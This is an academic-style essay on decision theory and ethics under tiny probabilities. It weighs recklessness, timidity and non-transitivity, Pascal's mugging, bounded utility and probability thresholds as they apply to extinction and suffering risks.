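If suffering has no upper limit, it can outweigh extinction in an expected-value calculation, just as extinction outweighed an ordinary catastrophe earlier. Kent estimates that extinction would prevent 10^17 future lives, a huge but finite loss. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000 therefore saves an expected 10^14 lives. But if the policy also raises the chance of the suffering game by any amount, even 1 in 10^300, its expected value is minus infinity.

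This side effect is plausible. Humans could cause suffering on an astronomical scale only if they survived long enough to become capable of it, so almost anything that helps humanity survive also makes such suffering slightly more likely. The reversal can also happen when the expected values are finite. If the worst future were as bad as losing 10^30 lives, the policy would do more harm than good by raising the chance of that future by more than 1 in 10^16.

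None of this assumes that suffering matters more than happiness. But someone who holds the total view and thinks the two matter equally must also count very long good futures. If the expected value of those futures is also infinite, the total is undefined, as in the Pasadena game. People who give suffering priority have a reason to base their decision on the bad futures.

Views that give more weight to suffering than to happiness differ in strength. Karl Popper wrote in 1945 that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when they belong to different people. A milder view is that happiness can make up for ordinary suffering but not for torture. The mildest is that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. Even this view can reverse the case for preventing extinction. In Wilkinson's model of spreading clusters, preventing extinction is infinitely good if good futures have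 a 51% chance and bad ones 49%, but infinitely bad if bad outcomes also count 10% more heavily than good ones.

Critics find it incredible that morality could favour the end of the world. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler who can destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. If minimising suffering were our only duty, the ruler would have to do it. Simon Knutsson has replied that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it would require the ruler to kill everyone if happier beings would replace them. Many people who give suffering priority also believe killing is wrong for other reasons. They usually try to make the future less bad if humanity survives, without trying to change its chance of survival.

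Another criticism of Popper's claim that no happiness can make up for pain is that most people willingly go through some pain for the sake of later pleasures, and don't seem to be making a mistake. This is less convincing against the narrower view that no happiness can make up for torture, since few people would accept a century of torture for any reward. But anyone who holds that view has to say where ordinary pain ends and torture begins, and why pain slightly milder than torture is so different in kind.

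### Limits and cancellation

Physics may limit how long suffering can last. Suppose nobody can suffer for more than 10^100 years. The expected suffering in the suffering game is then only about 333 years, because each doubling of the limit adds just one year. Raising the chance of that game by 1 in 10^30 would matter far less than lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000, so preventing extinction would again take priority.

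But this works only because long suffering is so improbable in the game. If there were instead a 1-in-10^30 chance that someone suffers for 10^100 years, the expected suffering would be 10^70 years, far more than the roughly 10^16 years of life in an expected 10^14 lives. With a limit, the expected suffering is finite but may still be large enough to outweigh extinction.

We would also have to be certain of the limit, for the reason Hájek and Smithson gave about the bank's funds. Beckstead and Thomas think that, as far as anyone knows, current cosmology leaves various kinds of infinite outcomes possible. Some of Pascal's critics have suggested that a human mind could appreciate even an infinite reward only finitely. That seems less comforting about pain, because pain in its billionth year still hurts whether or not the victim can grasp how long it has lasted.

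Tiny probabilities on opposite sides might also cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't. If this god is as probable as Pascal's, there is no reason to bet either way. Similarly, if humanity survives, it might create vast suffering, but it might also prevent some, for example among wild animals or on other planets.

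This reply is reasonable when the stakes are finite, because nearly equal probabilities almost cancel out, but with infinite stakes they must be exactly equal. Suppose a policy raises the chance of infinite suffering by 3 in 10^30 in one way and lowers it in another by an amount one part in a trillion smaller. The remaining chance of 3 in 10^42 still gives the policy an infinitely bad expected value. Pascal's defenders don't expect the probabilities to be exactly equal anyway. Some dismiss the stranger gods because no tradition supports them, and William Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than the alternatives, and so more probable.

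Perhaps we don't know which way the balance tips. But if the only consideration that counts is one we can't estimate, it is hard to see how we could rule out any option. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a way around this for infinite rewards, drawing on Bostrom. Whatever best helps our descendants survive and flourish is probably good by finite standards, and probably also gives them the best chance of an infinite reward, if there is one. People who care most about finite outcomes and those who care most about infinite ones could then agree on what to do. The possibility of infinite suffering makes this agreement less likely, because flourishing descendants would be better able both to prevent such suffering and to cause it.

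### Does further suffering ever stop mattering?

The most direct solution is to put a lower bound on value, so that beyond some point more suffering makes an outcome hardly any worse. The suffering game then has a finite expectation, and a tiny enough chance of it cannot outweigh extinction. Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude negative timidity. A negatively timid person will sometimes refuse a deal that would greatly reduce the suffering at stake because it would slightly raise the chance of suffering.

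Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has such a bound. They are sceptical even of the view, held by some philosophers, that extra years of happy life eventually lose their value. The case that extra years of misery eventually become less bad seems weaker. A person might grow tired of endless pleasures, but an extra year of bad life doesn't seem less bad because many others came before it. A bound is even harder to accept if the suffering falls on new people, each in pain for the first time.

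A lower bound also favors some strange gambles. Suppose that 10^10 years of misery is already very close to the bound, and consider this choice, adapted from Beckstead and Thomas's example about happy lives.

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10^10 years of misery | 1 hour of happiness |
| Option 2 | 10^80 years of misery | 1 hour and 1 second of happiness |

Heads is already nearly as bad as anything can be, so the additional misery in option 2 makes it almost no worse. If the bound is close enough, the extra second of happiness outweighs that misery, and option 2 is the better choice, even though it risks multiplying the misery by 10^70 to gain one second of happiness. Beckstead and Thomas find this extreme risk-seeking especially implausible, and think their arguments are even stronger against negative timidity than against timidity about gains.

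Rejecting the bound also leads to a problem. Suppose you face a 1-in-10^30 chance of 10^6945 years of agony, and someone offers to make the agony ten times shorter if you accept a probability at most 1.01 times its previous value. That looks like an excellent deal, and so does each further deal on the same terms. But after 6,943 of them, you have exchanged agony that would almost certainly never have happened for 100 years of agony that certainly will. To avoid this result, you must refuse one of the deals, as a negatively timid person would, or deny that a long series of improvements always adds up to an improvement.

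## Should a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweigh many certain lives?

A series of deals can also look good one at a time but terrible together when the prize is happy life. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, or about 0.998. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

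Together, the trades exchanged a sure year of life for almost certain death, even though each one looked worthwhile on its own. Francis, in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, changes the story so that each ticket saves ten times as many people as the one before. This makes a trade harder to refuse, because turning down extra years for yourself harms nobody else, while turning down a trade in lives gives up nine more people for each one you save, just to avoid a 0.1% drop in the chance of success.

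### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three awkward features:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite payoff that is better to have with that probability than the sure one.
- Timidity: in some cases, no finite increase in a payoff makes up for a slight drop in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
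- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

To see why, suppose that a theory is neither timid nor non-transitive.

1. Since the theory isn't timid, there is some size of drop in probability, say 0.1%, that a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for.
2. Start with any sure payoff x. There must be a payoff y1 that is better to have with probability 0.999 than x for certain.
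3. There must also be a payoff y2 that is better to have with probability 0.999^2 than y1 with probability 0.999, and so on.
4. Pick any probability p above zero. After enough steps the probability falls to p, if we make the last drop a little smaller so that it lands exactly there.
5. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than x for certain. This works for every x and every p, so the theory is reckless.

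It takes about 11,500 steps of 0.1% to reach 1 in 100,000, the chance in Programme E. A stricter definition of "slight" requires more steps, but always a finite number. The proof doesn't use expected value, so someone who rejects expected value still has to accept one of the three features.

### How far the trades go when the prize is survival

Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or gain a chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen. The table shows how large that chance must be for the two options to have the same expected value.

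| Lives lost in extinction | Chance of prevention that matches a million certain lives |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10^17 (Kent's estimate) | 1 in 100 billion |
| 10^29 | 1 in 10^23 |

The last row is for a future in which humanity settles space. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, cites a 2003 paper in which Bostrom suggested that the local supercluster of galaxies could contain 10^23 humans. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by 1 in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 people. This requires the future to contain more than 10^29 lives. Russell points out that sacrificing those 100,000 people would almost certainly do no good.

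Even so, choosing prevention in any of these rows doesn't make someone reckless. Recklessness requires that for every probability, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the certain lives. If extinction would mean losing 10^17 lives, a 1-in-200-billion chance of preventing it is worth less than the million certain lives, and there is no larger prize to offer. Someone can therefore choose Programme E, or even choose a 1-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction over a million certain lives, and still reject recklessness. Someone who goes by expected value is reckless only if value has no upper limit.

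A limit on the number of lives also makes the devil's trades less tempting. Starting from a million lives, he reaches 10^17 after 11 tenfold increases, when the chance of success is still 98.9%. Getting that chance down to 1 in 100 billion would take about 25,000 trades, and to avoid running out of people, he would have to make most of them barely better than break-even. It isn't obvious that anyone should accept such a long series of trades on those terms.

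But all this depends on knowing the limit. Someone who gives even a small probability to futures of every finite size can't avoid the problem this way, just as a gambler can't if the bank might have unlimited funds.

### The case against timidity

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues for recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. Wilkinson first questions the intuition that recklessness is absurd. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance, and other people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat 1% as zero, their feelings about much smaller chances probably deserve little weight. This weakens one objection to recklessness but doesn't show that recklessness is right. The feeling that each of the devil's trades is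 a bargain is also an intuition about probability, so it may be unreliable too. Wilkinson grants that someone might find it more plausible to refuse one of the trades than to accept them all.

Wilkinson also discusses Bradley Monton's argument that we live only once, so we gain nothing by choosing gambles that pay off only in the very long run. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral choices, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. This reply is less helpful for extinction because, at odds of 1 in 100 billion, it would take roughly 100 billion separate programmes before one was likely to prevent an extinction.

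Beckstead and Thomas give an example that doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. In a raffle, there is a 10% chance that someone draws the golden ticket, in which case a machine saves 1,000 lives. A timid person might say that this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose an engineer modifies the machine to save 10,000 people, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. This is surely an improvement, since the chance of saving more people adds 891 to the expected number of lives saved, and the chance of a fault subtracts a thousandth of a life. The next modification raises the first number to 100,000 and lowers the second to 998. After 1,000 modifications, the machine saves 10^1,003 people if it works and nobody if it fails.

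If every modification is an improvement, then by transitivity a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. A timid person who denies this has to reject one of the modifications, which means saying that one more death, in an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, matters more than saving ten times as many people in an event 99 times as likely. Someone who thinks value has an upper limit can say this consistently, though not comfortably, about a late modification, when the machine already saves so many people that saving more would add almost no value.

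Another argument concerns events too far away for anyone here to affect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone in a distant galaxy will save a million people there, and you have to choose between two rescues here. The small rescue has a 0.01% chance of saving a million people, and it can succeed only if the distant rescue fails. The large rescue saves a trillion people if the distant rescue succeeds, and fails otherwise. It is therefore 1,000 times as likely to work as the small one and would save a million times as many people.

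The choice looks different if we count the people in both places. The small rescue gives a 10.01% chance of at least a million survivors, while the large one gives a 10% chance of a trillion and a million. In some such case, a timid person has to say that the large rescue is no better than the small one, however many more people it saves. But if the distant rescuer had never tried, even a timid person would choose the large rescue. Their ranking therefore depends on what somebody in another galaxy does, even though that person's actions don't affect what either rescue achieves.

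Russell derives recklessness more directly from the same idea. The table below applies his method to a choice between saving 1 million people for certain and a 1-in-4 chance of saving 5 million. The four cases are equally likely, and the figures are in millions.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure rescue here | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot here | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People saved far away in any event | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
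| Total with the sure rescue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the long shot | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The possible totals are 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the sure rescue, and 1, 2, 3 and 5 with the long shot, with the same probabilities. The long shot is therefore better when we include the distant galaxy, and if the galaxy is irrelevant, the long shot is also better when we leave the galaxy out. With 100,000 equally likely cases instead of four, the same reasoning shows that a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving slightly more than 100 billion people is better than saving a million for certain.

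This argument needs only two principles. The first is that distant events don't affect which option is better. The second, stochastic dominance, is that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Few decision theorists reject stochastic dominance, so timid people mostly have to give up the first principle.

### Trouble with the distant galaxy

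Russell still doesn't find the argument persuasive, because the first principle leads to a contradiction when gambles have no largest prize. He adapts a proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. Zachary Goodsell applied that proof to the aggregation of welfare in 2021.

Let W be a St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Let X and Y be games with the same probabilities but one life fewer in each prize (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is clearly better than either X or Y. If distant events are irrelevant, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy, with the same coin tosses deciding both games, must be better than playing X here and Y there.

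An extra coin can link X and Y to W, whose prize is w lives. If the coin lands heads, X gives 1 life and Y gives 2w − 1. If it lands tails, X gives 2w − 1 and Y gives 1. X and Y each still have the right odds, with 1 life half of the time, 3 a quarter of the time, and so on. But together they always give 1 + (2w − 1) = 2w lives, exactly what the two copies of W give. The two copies of W would therefore have to be better than themselves.

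We have to reject at least one of these principles. Seidenfeld and colleagues concluded that two gambles with the same probabilities of the same prizes need not be equally good, which means giving up stochastic dominance. Russell thinks this is untenable, because it would make the value of a gamble depend on which coins we toss. We could instead deny that more good lives in one galaxy can always make up for losses in another, but this suggests that a galaxy can be so full of good lives that adding more makes little difference. The remaining option is to accept that distant events sometimes matter.

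The principle could still hold for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the four-case table requires only this restricted version. Russell accepts that the restricted version is consistent but asks what could justify it, since distant events seem irrelevant for the same reason whether a gamble has finitely or infinitely many outcomes. This is a fair reason for doubt, but probably not a decisive one, because many principles hold for finite quantities but fail for infinite ones.

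Wilkinson's favourite argument, which Russell restates, is about what we might learn. We know little about how many good lives there were in the ancient Indus Valley. If we are uncertain enough about this, adding those lives to both options can make a long shot stochastically dominate a sure benefit, much as the distant galaxy did. Someone who rejects recklessness must then prefer the long shot while the number is uncertain, but would stop preferring it if archaeologists discovered the number, whatever it was. Wilkinson asks why this person should need years of research when they already know what they would conclude.

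Wilkinson appears to assume that if A is no better than B whatever we learn, then A is no better than B now. Russell shows that reckless people can't accept this either. If two St. Petersburg games are independent, and each prize in the second is one life larger than in the first, then the second game is better. But whatever finite prize the second game turns out to give, a reckless person would rather have the first game, still unplayed, so the second is no better whatever they learn. Together with stochastic dominance, Wilkinson's assumption implies that recklessness is false, so the assumption can't be used to defend recklessness.

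Russell finds a weaker assumption that supports recklessness of at least one kind, about good outcomes or about bad ones. Suppose, for example, that n happy lives have a utility of −1/2^n, so that no lives have a utility of −1, one life −1/2 and two lives −1/4. Adding a known number of distant lives multiplies every utility by the same factor, so it never changes the ranking of options. The theory is timid about happy lives, because no number of them can bring the utility above zero. But if we count miserable lives as negative values of n, one miserable life has a utility of −2 and ten have −1,024, with no lower limit. Someone who accepts this formula to avoid chasing tiny chances of a vast good future would have to chase tiny chances of preventing vast misery.

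### Two islands

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* gives a newer defence that doesn't need a distant galaxy. In its example, a volcano threatens two islands, and a rescue captain can head for only one. The captain is sure to reach the small island, which has one inhabitant, and has a 1/3 chance of reaching the large one, which has four. Suppose at first that each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Each then has a 1/5 chance of survival if the captain goes there, and a higher chance, 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15, if the captain tries for the large island. Trying for the large island therefore seems better for everyone.

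If we then find out who lives where, we learn the identities of the people who would be saved in each case, but their number stays the same. That shouldn't matter morally, so the large island is still the better choice. By the same reasoning, with n people on the small island, m people on the large one, and a probability p of reaching the large one, the large island is better whenever p × m is greater than n, as expected value implies.

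This is probably the best argument for recklessness about saving lives, because nobody has to accept a lower chance of survival in exchange for a larger prize. A timid person who rejects it must say that an option can be worse overall even though it gives everyone a better chance of living. They might reply that ensuring someone survives matters in addition to each person's chances. That reply would be strong if the islanders were the last humans alive, since the survivors might rebuild.

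For people now living, the argument implies that a chance of saving 8 billion people is better than saving a million for certain if the chance is above about 1 in 8,000. It doesn't cover the 10^17 future lives in Kent's estimate, because people who may never exist are not in danger now.

Kowalczyk admits that these premises also contradict each other if infinitely many people might be in danger. One option can then give every person a better chance, although both options have the same probabilities of saving the same numbers of people. Kowalczyk compares this with Galileo's puzzle about infinite collections. Many whole numbers are not squares, yet the whole numbers and the squares can be paired one to one. Principles about size that work for finite collections conflict for infinite ones, but we still trust them in finite cases. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*,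 also find a conflict between what is better for everyone and what is sure to turn out better, and it affects many theories besides utilitarianism and expected value. Problems with infinite populations alone therefore don't show that recklessness is the source of the conflict.

### Pascal's mugger

The best-known objection to recklessness is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a 2007 online post. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to simulate and kill a number of people far too large to write out in digits. He is almost certainly lying, but if you give his threat any fixed probability above zero, a large enough number makes paying the better choice by expected value. In a 2009 dialogue by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a vast reward.

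Recklessness doesn't always require you to pay the mugger, because larger promises can be less likely to be true. If you think a promise of 2N lives is at most half as likely to be true as a promise of N lives, doubling the promise never raises its expected value. You can therefore refuse to pay, but only if your probability keeps falling for every larger number. If you give even a 1-in-10^30 chance to the mugger being able and willing to deliver whatever he names, he can name a number large enough that paying has the higher expected value.

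A related problem can arise even when experts are reliable. In Kowalczyk's example, an expert says that a small donation has a 1-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 expected lives. If that probability could be off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion either way, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. So even if recklessness is true, you can't be confident that donating is better than saving one person for certain.

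This is a good reason to hesitate over a precise-looking estimate, but an expected-value calculation averages over the possible errors. If the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the answer is still 1.25 lives. To reject the donation on these grounds, you need a reason to think such estimates are usually too high. That seems plausible for programmes that claim to prevent extinction, since the people making the estimates often want the funding.

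### Gambles better than all their prizes

Reckless people face a deeper problem even if they don't use expected value. As with the gambles on suffering, Beckstead and Thomas can combine ever smaller chances of ever larger payoffs into a single gamble, which a reckless person must consider better than any outcome it could produce.

This brings two attractive principles into conflict. The first is that if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens, then A is at least as good as B. By this principle, the whole gamble is at least as good as each of its separate chances. The second is that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. The gamble is better than each of its own outcomes, so by the second principle it would be better than itself. Reckless people must give up one of these principles, and Beckstead and Thomas find the first more compelling.

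Without the second, it is hard to use information sensibly. In the puzzle of the two envelopes, you know that if you open yours, you will pay a dollar to swap. You should therefore be willing to pay 50 cents to keep it sealed, even though looking is free. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that people with such preferences violate an extension of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle to infinitely many cases. Under this principle, roughly, an option that is at least as good as another in every case is at least as good overall. They compare such people to those who violate the standard axioms in more ordinary choices.

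Timid theories with bounded utility avoid these problems, so Russell thinks they are more attractive than they first appear. But he doesn't conclude that recklessness is false, and he says every consistent position he has found is strange.

One way to avoid both recklessness and timidity is to give up transitivity, as Larry Temkin has suggested in other contexts. You could then accept each of the devil's trades and still think the last ticket is worse than the first. But if you would pay a little for each improvement, the devil could lead you through all 50,000 trades, charge you to return to the first ticket, and start again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think the paradox makes it reasonable to take that option more seriously.

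Christian Tarsney has defended the view that stochastic dominance is the only requirement for ranking gambles. On this view, the long shot and the sure rescue are often incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In those cases, the view implies neither that a million people should die for a minute chance of preventing extinction nor that they shouldn't.

### If you aren't sure which theory is right

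Someone might look at these arguments and conclude that timidity is probably true. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this may not be enough to avoid recklessness. Suppose you use expected utility to deal with uncertainty about morality as well as about facts, and each theory you take seriously also ranks gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that you prefer one option to another whenever some of these theories favour it and none opposes it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utility is a weighted sum of theirs:

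u = a1 × u1 + a2 × u2 + … + an × un,

where every weight is above zero. If even one of these utilities has no upper limit, then neither does the sum, and your preferences are reckless.

For example, suppose you give 99.9% of the weight to a theory on which saving lives beyond the first million adds no value, and 0.1% to one on which every life counts equally. Saving a million people for certain has a utility of a million on both theories, so a small chance p of saving N people is better if p × N is more than about a billion. If preventing extinction would save 10^17 lives, trying to prevent it is better than saving the million for certain if the chance of success is more than 1 in 100 million. For someone who is sure that every life counts equally, the threshold is 1 in 100 billion. You therefore require a chance 1,000 times higher than that person does, but you would still accept an arbitrarily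 small chance if enough future lives were at stake.

The result assumes that all the theories you consider treat more lives as good. If you also give some weight to a theory on which more lives are bad without limit, the theories may cancel out, or you may end up reckless in the opposite direction.

One can avoid the conclusion by rejecting this way of handling moral uncertainty. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend the rule that you should follow whichever theory you think is most likely to be true. Someone who is 51% confident in a timid theory and 49% confident in a reckless one can then ignore the reckless one. But if new arguments reversed those percentages, they would have to follow the reckless theory, and might then have to sacrifice the million people.

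## Do caps, thresholds or attitudes to risk solve the problem?

Anyone who wants to avoid recklessness has to depart from expected value. Beckstead and Thomas consider three plausible ways to do so, which are to limit how much outcomes can matter, give extra weight to bad results out of caution, or ignore very small chances. This section applies each to a choice between M, which removes a 1% chance of losing 4 billion lives, and E, which removes a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction. With Kent's 10^17 future lives at stake, plain expected value favours E, which saves 10^12 lives in expectation, compared with 40 million for M.

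### A limit on how bad things can get

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1970 that a rational person's utility must be bounded, because otherwise the St. Petersburg paradox arises. One simple way to cap losses is to let the badness of losing x lives be

K(1 − e^(−x/K)),

where e is about 2.718 and K is the cap. While x is much smaller than K, the formula gives almost exactly x, so each death counts in full. Once x is several times larger than K, the badness levels off just below K, and further deaths add almost nothing.

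With K at 10^11, M's catastrophe has a badness of 3.92 billion and extinction 100 billion. The stakes ratio falls from 25 million to about 25. Multiplying by the probabilities gives an expected badness of 39 million for M and 1 million for E.

| Cap K (lives) | Value of M | Value of E | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 33 million | 100,000 | M |
| 10^11 | 39 million | 1 million | M |
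| 10^12 | 40 million | 10 million | M |
| 10^13 | 40 million | 100 million | E |
| 10^15 | 40 million | 10 billion | E |

A cap prevents recklessness. With K at 10^11, nobody applying the cap would give up M to remove a danger less likely than about 1 in 2,550, however many lives it threatened. But the ranking of M and E reverses when K passes roughly 4 × 10^12 lives, the same threshold that separated the two programmes at the start. Someone who sets the cap at 3 trillion would fund M, while someone who sets it at 5 trillion would fund E, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show which of them is right.

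One argument for a cap, apart from the wish to escape the paradox, starts from the Continuity axiom. The axiom implies that some small chance of a terrible gamble, with nothing happening otherwise, is exactly as bad as one certain death. If losses have no limit, Menger's method gives us a gamble with ever larger losses and infinitely bad expected utility. Any chance of that gamble above zero, however small, is worse than one death, and a zero chance is better. No probability makes the two equally bad, so Continuity fails. To keep the axiom, we have to accept a limit on losses.

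The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar argument, using a prize of infinite utility, and concludes that the standard axioms guarantee a cap. That conclusion follows only if the axioms cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Someone who applies them only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, like M and E, can satisfy all four without any cap. The encyclopedia also mentions a possible reply, that a person facing the St. Petersburg game has a good reason to drop Continuity. Even if the argument works, it shows only that there is a cap, not whether K is 10^11 or 10^13.

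Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, raises the ethical objection that anyone who combines bounded utility with the total view will sometimes prefer an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people. Suppose, for example, that 4 billion people are in danger. We can hold a lottery in which exactly 9.9% of them die, or take a 10% chance that they all die together. The gamble gives everyone a higher chance of dying. Yet with K at 10^11, the formula above gives the gamble an expected badness of 392 million and the lottery 395 million, so the gamble ranks as better. This happens because each further death counts for slightly less, which makes the total badness smaller when the deaths are concentrated in one outcome.

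Caps don't even rule out long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too, but can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide a grim history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If total value has an upper limit and a good past has already brought the world close to it, the second policy may be the better one. (The other costs of timidity, such as dependence on distant galaxies, apply here as well.)

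### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolas Bernoulli's proposal to count very small probabilities as zero needs a cut-off. Buffon later suggested 1 in 10,000, noting that a healthy 56-year-old man ignores his chance of dying within the next 24 hours, which is about 1 in 10,000 according to mortality tables. With that threshold, E is worth nothing and M is still worth 40 million lives.

The Marquis de Condorcet, who reasoned similarly, preferred a threshold of 1 in 144,768. E's chance of 1 in 100,000 is above that, so E counts in full and outweighs M by a factor of 25,000. It would be odd if the fate of future generations depended on whether we chose Buffon's threshold or Condorcet's. Buffon's justification is also weak, because what people ignore may not be what they ought to ignore. A man who ignores his daily risk of death for a year has ignored a total risk of about 3.5%.

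Among modern defenders of discounting, Bradley Monton thinks we must ignore small enough probabilities, while Nicholas Smith thinks only that we may. Smith argues that decision theory already tells us to ignore outcomes with probability zero, and nobody has to follow such a rule with infinite precision, so some tolerance around zero must be acceptable. He lets the threshold vary from one decision to another, which stops people from dismissing half a million separate one-in-a-million risks with a single rule. But because Smith only permits discounting, an official could ignore the chance of extinction and fund M, or count it and fund E, and Smith could call neither choice irrational.

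A more basic problem is that probabilities depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. M's catastrophe has a 1% chance, but if we divide it into 200 equally likely versions with slightly different death tolls, each has a chance of 1 in 20,000. Every version then falls below Buffon's threshold, which makes M worthless too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a shuffled pack of cards can end up in about 8 × 10^67 orders, each far too improbable to count, although one of them is certain to occur. If the possible death tolls form a continuous range, every exact figure may have probability zero.

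Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by discounting the tails. We rank the outcomes from worst to best, set aside those at each end up to a total probability of, say, 1 in 10,000 per end, and average the rest. The outcomes set aside serve only to break ties. Splitting an outcome into finer versions no longer matters, because those versions stay next to one another in the ranking. Wilkinson's rule for undefined expected values also trims both ends, but it shrinks the trimmed portion towards zero instead of keeping it fixed.

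Suppose that the catastrophes M and E address are the only two dangers and can't both happen. The ignored part at the bottom then contains all of the extinction risk and a small part of the mass-death risk. M is still worth almost 40 million lives, far more than E, which is worth about 40,000. E has that value because removing the extinction risk moves slightly more of the mass-death risk into the ignored part.

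But suppose that the total risk of extinction from all causes is 1 in 1,000, and that E lowers it by 1 in 100,000. The ignored part covers only a tenth of that risk, so E's reduction counts in full and is again worth 10^12 lives. The reduction also counts in full if some future worse than extinction has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance, because that future takes up the whole ignored part and extinction falls outside it. Tail discounting therefore lets someone dismiss E only if they think that extinction and everything worse are very improbable in total.

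The repaired rule also gives strange results near its threshold. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating a single life that falls just above it, even if the two chances differ by only a few trillionths of a percent. If the threshold is 0.00001, then for any sure benefit, a 0.000011 chance of some finite payoff can still be better. Anyone who objected to the smaller chance will probably object to this one too.

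Yoaav Isaacs showed in 2016 that Smith's principle has a different problem. Together with a consistency principle that Smith also accepts, it sometimes leads people to take any amount of risk for almost no reward. A simple threshold shows how this can start. An official who ignores every chance below 1 in 10,000 would accept a 1-in-20,000 chance of extinction to save ten dollars. Using small chances as tie-breakers doesn't help, because the options aren't tied when one of them saves ten dollars.

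Discounters can also change their minds in a way that costs them money. The choice between M and E was equivalent to one that arises only if an event with a 1% chance occurs, when the options are 4 billion certain deaths or a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction. Before the event, the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000, so someone with Buffon's threshold ignores it and funds M. If the event occurs, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, and the same person would pay to switch to E. This violates the Independence axiom and allows a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person with a sure loss. Kosonen considers this a difficult challenge for the view.

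### Would a threshold remove the far future from the calculation?

Many people who like discounting hope that it will let them set aside speculative arguments about the distant future. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that it won't. Estimates of this century's extinction risk are, Kosonen says, above any reasonable threshold for ignoring it, unless we describe the risk very narrowly, for example as an asteroid strike on a particular day in 2055. Extinction usually still matters under tail discounting too, for the reasons already given.

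Another objection is that if we ignore unlikely futures, such as the settlement of space, too few future people remain to dominate the comparison. Kosonen compares ways of spending 10,000 dollars, which would save about 2.5 lives if given to a malaria charity. The estimates of what the same money would do against three causes of extinction are from Francis, and the last column of the table is calculated from them by division.

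| Use of 10,000 dollars | Reduction in this century's extinction risk | Future lives needed to match the malaria charity |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | about 80,000 trillion |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | about 125 trillion |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | about 25 billion |

If the population stays at 11 billion and people live for 80 years, 140 trillion people would live over the next million years, enough for the two lower rows. The last row requires less than 300 more years of human survival. These results depend heavily on the population staying stable. If only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, as Geruso and Spears project, pandemic prevention falls short by a factor of thousands and AI safety roughly breaks even.

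The best objection is that the chance of making any difference in the middle column, 1 in 10 billion, is far below the thresholds of Buffon and Condorcet, so a donor who accepts either one could ignore it even if extinction itself is likely. A donor with a threshold of 1 in a trillion would still have to count it. Kosonen answers with a case in which an asteroid is approaching and we have many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. If 100,000 interceptors each have a 1-in-20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, launching them all would give a 99.3% chance of success. Yet if each operator ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, nobody launches anything. She concludes that donors should perhaps ask what they can achieve together, and estimates that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

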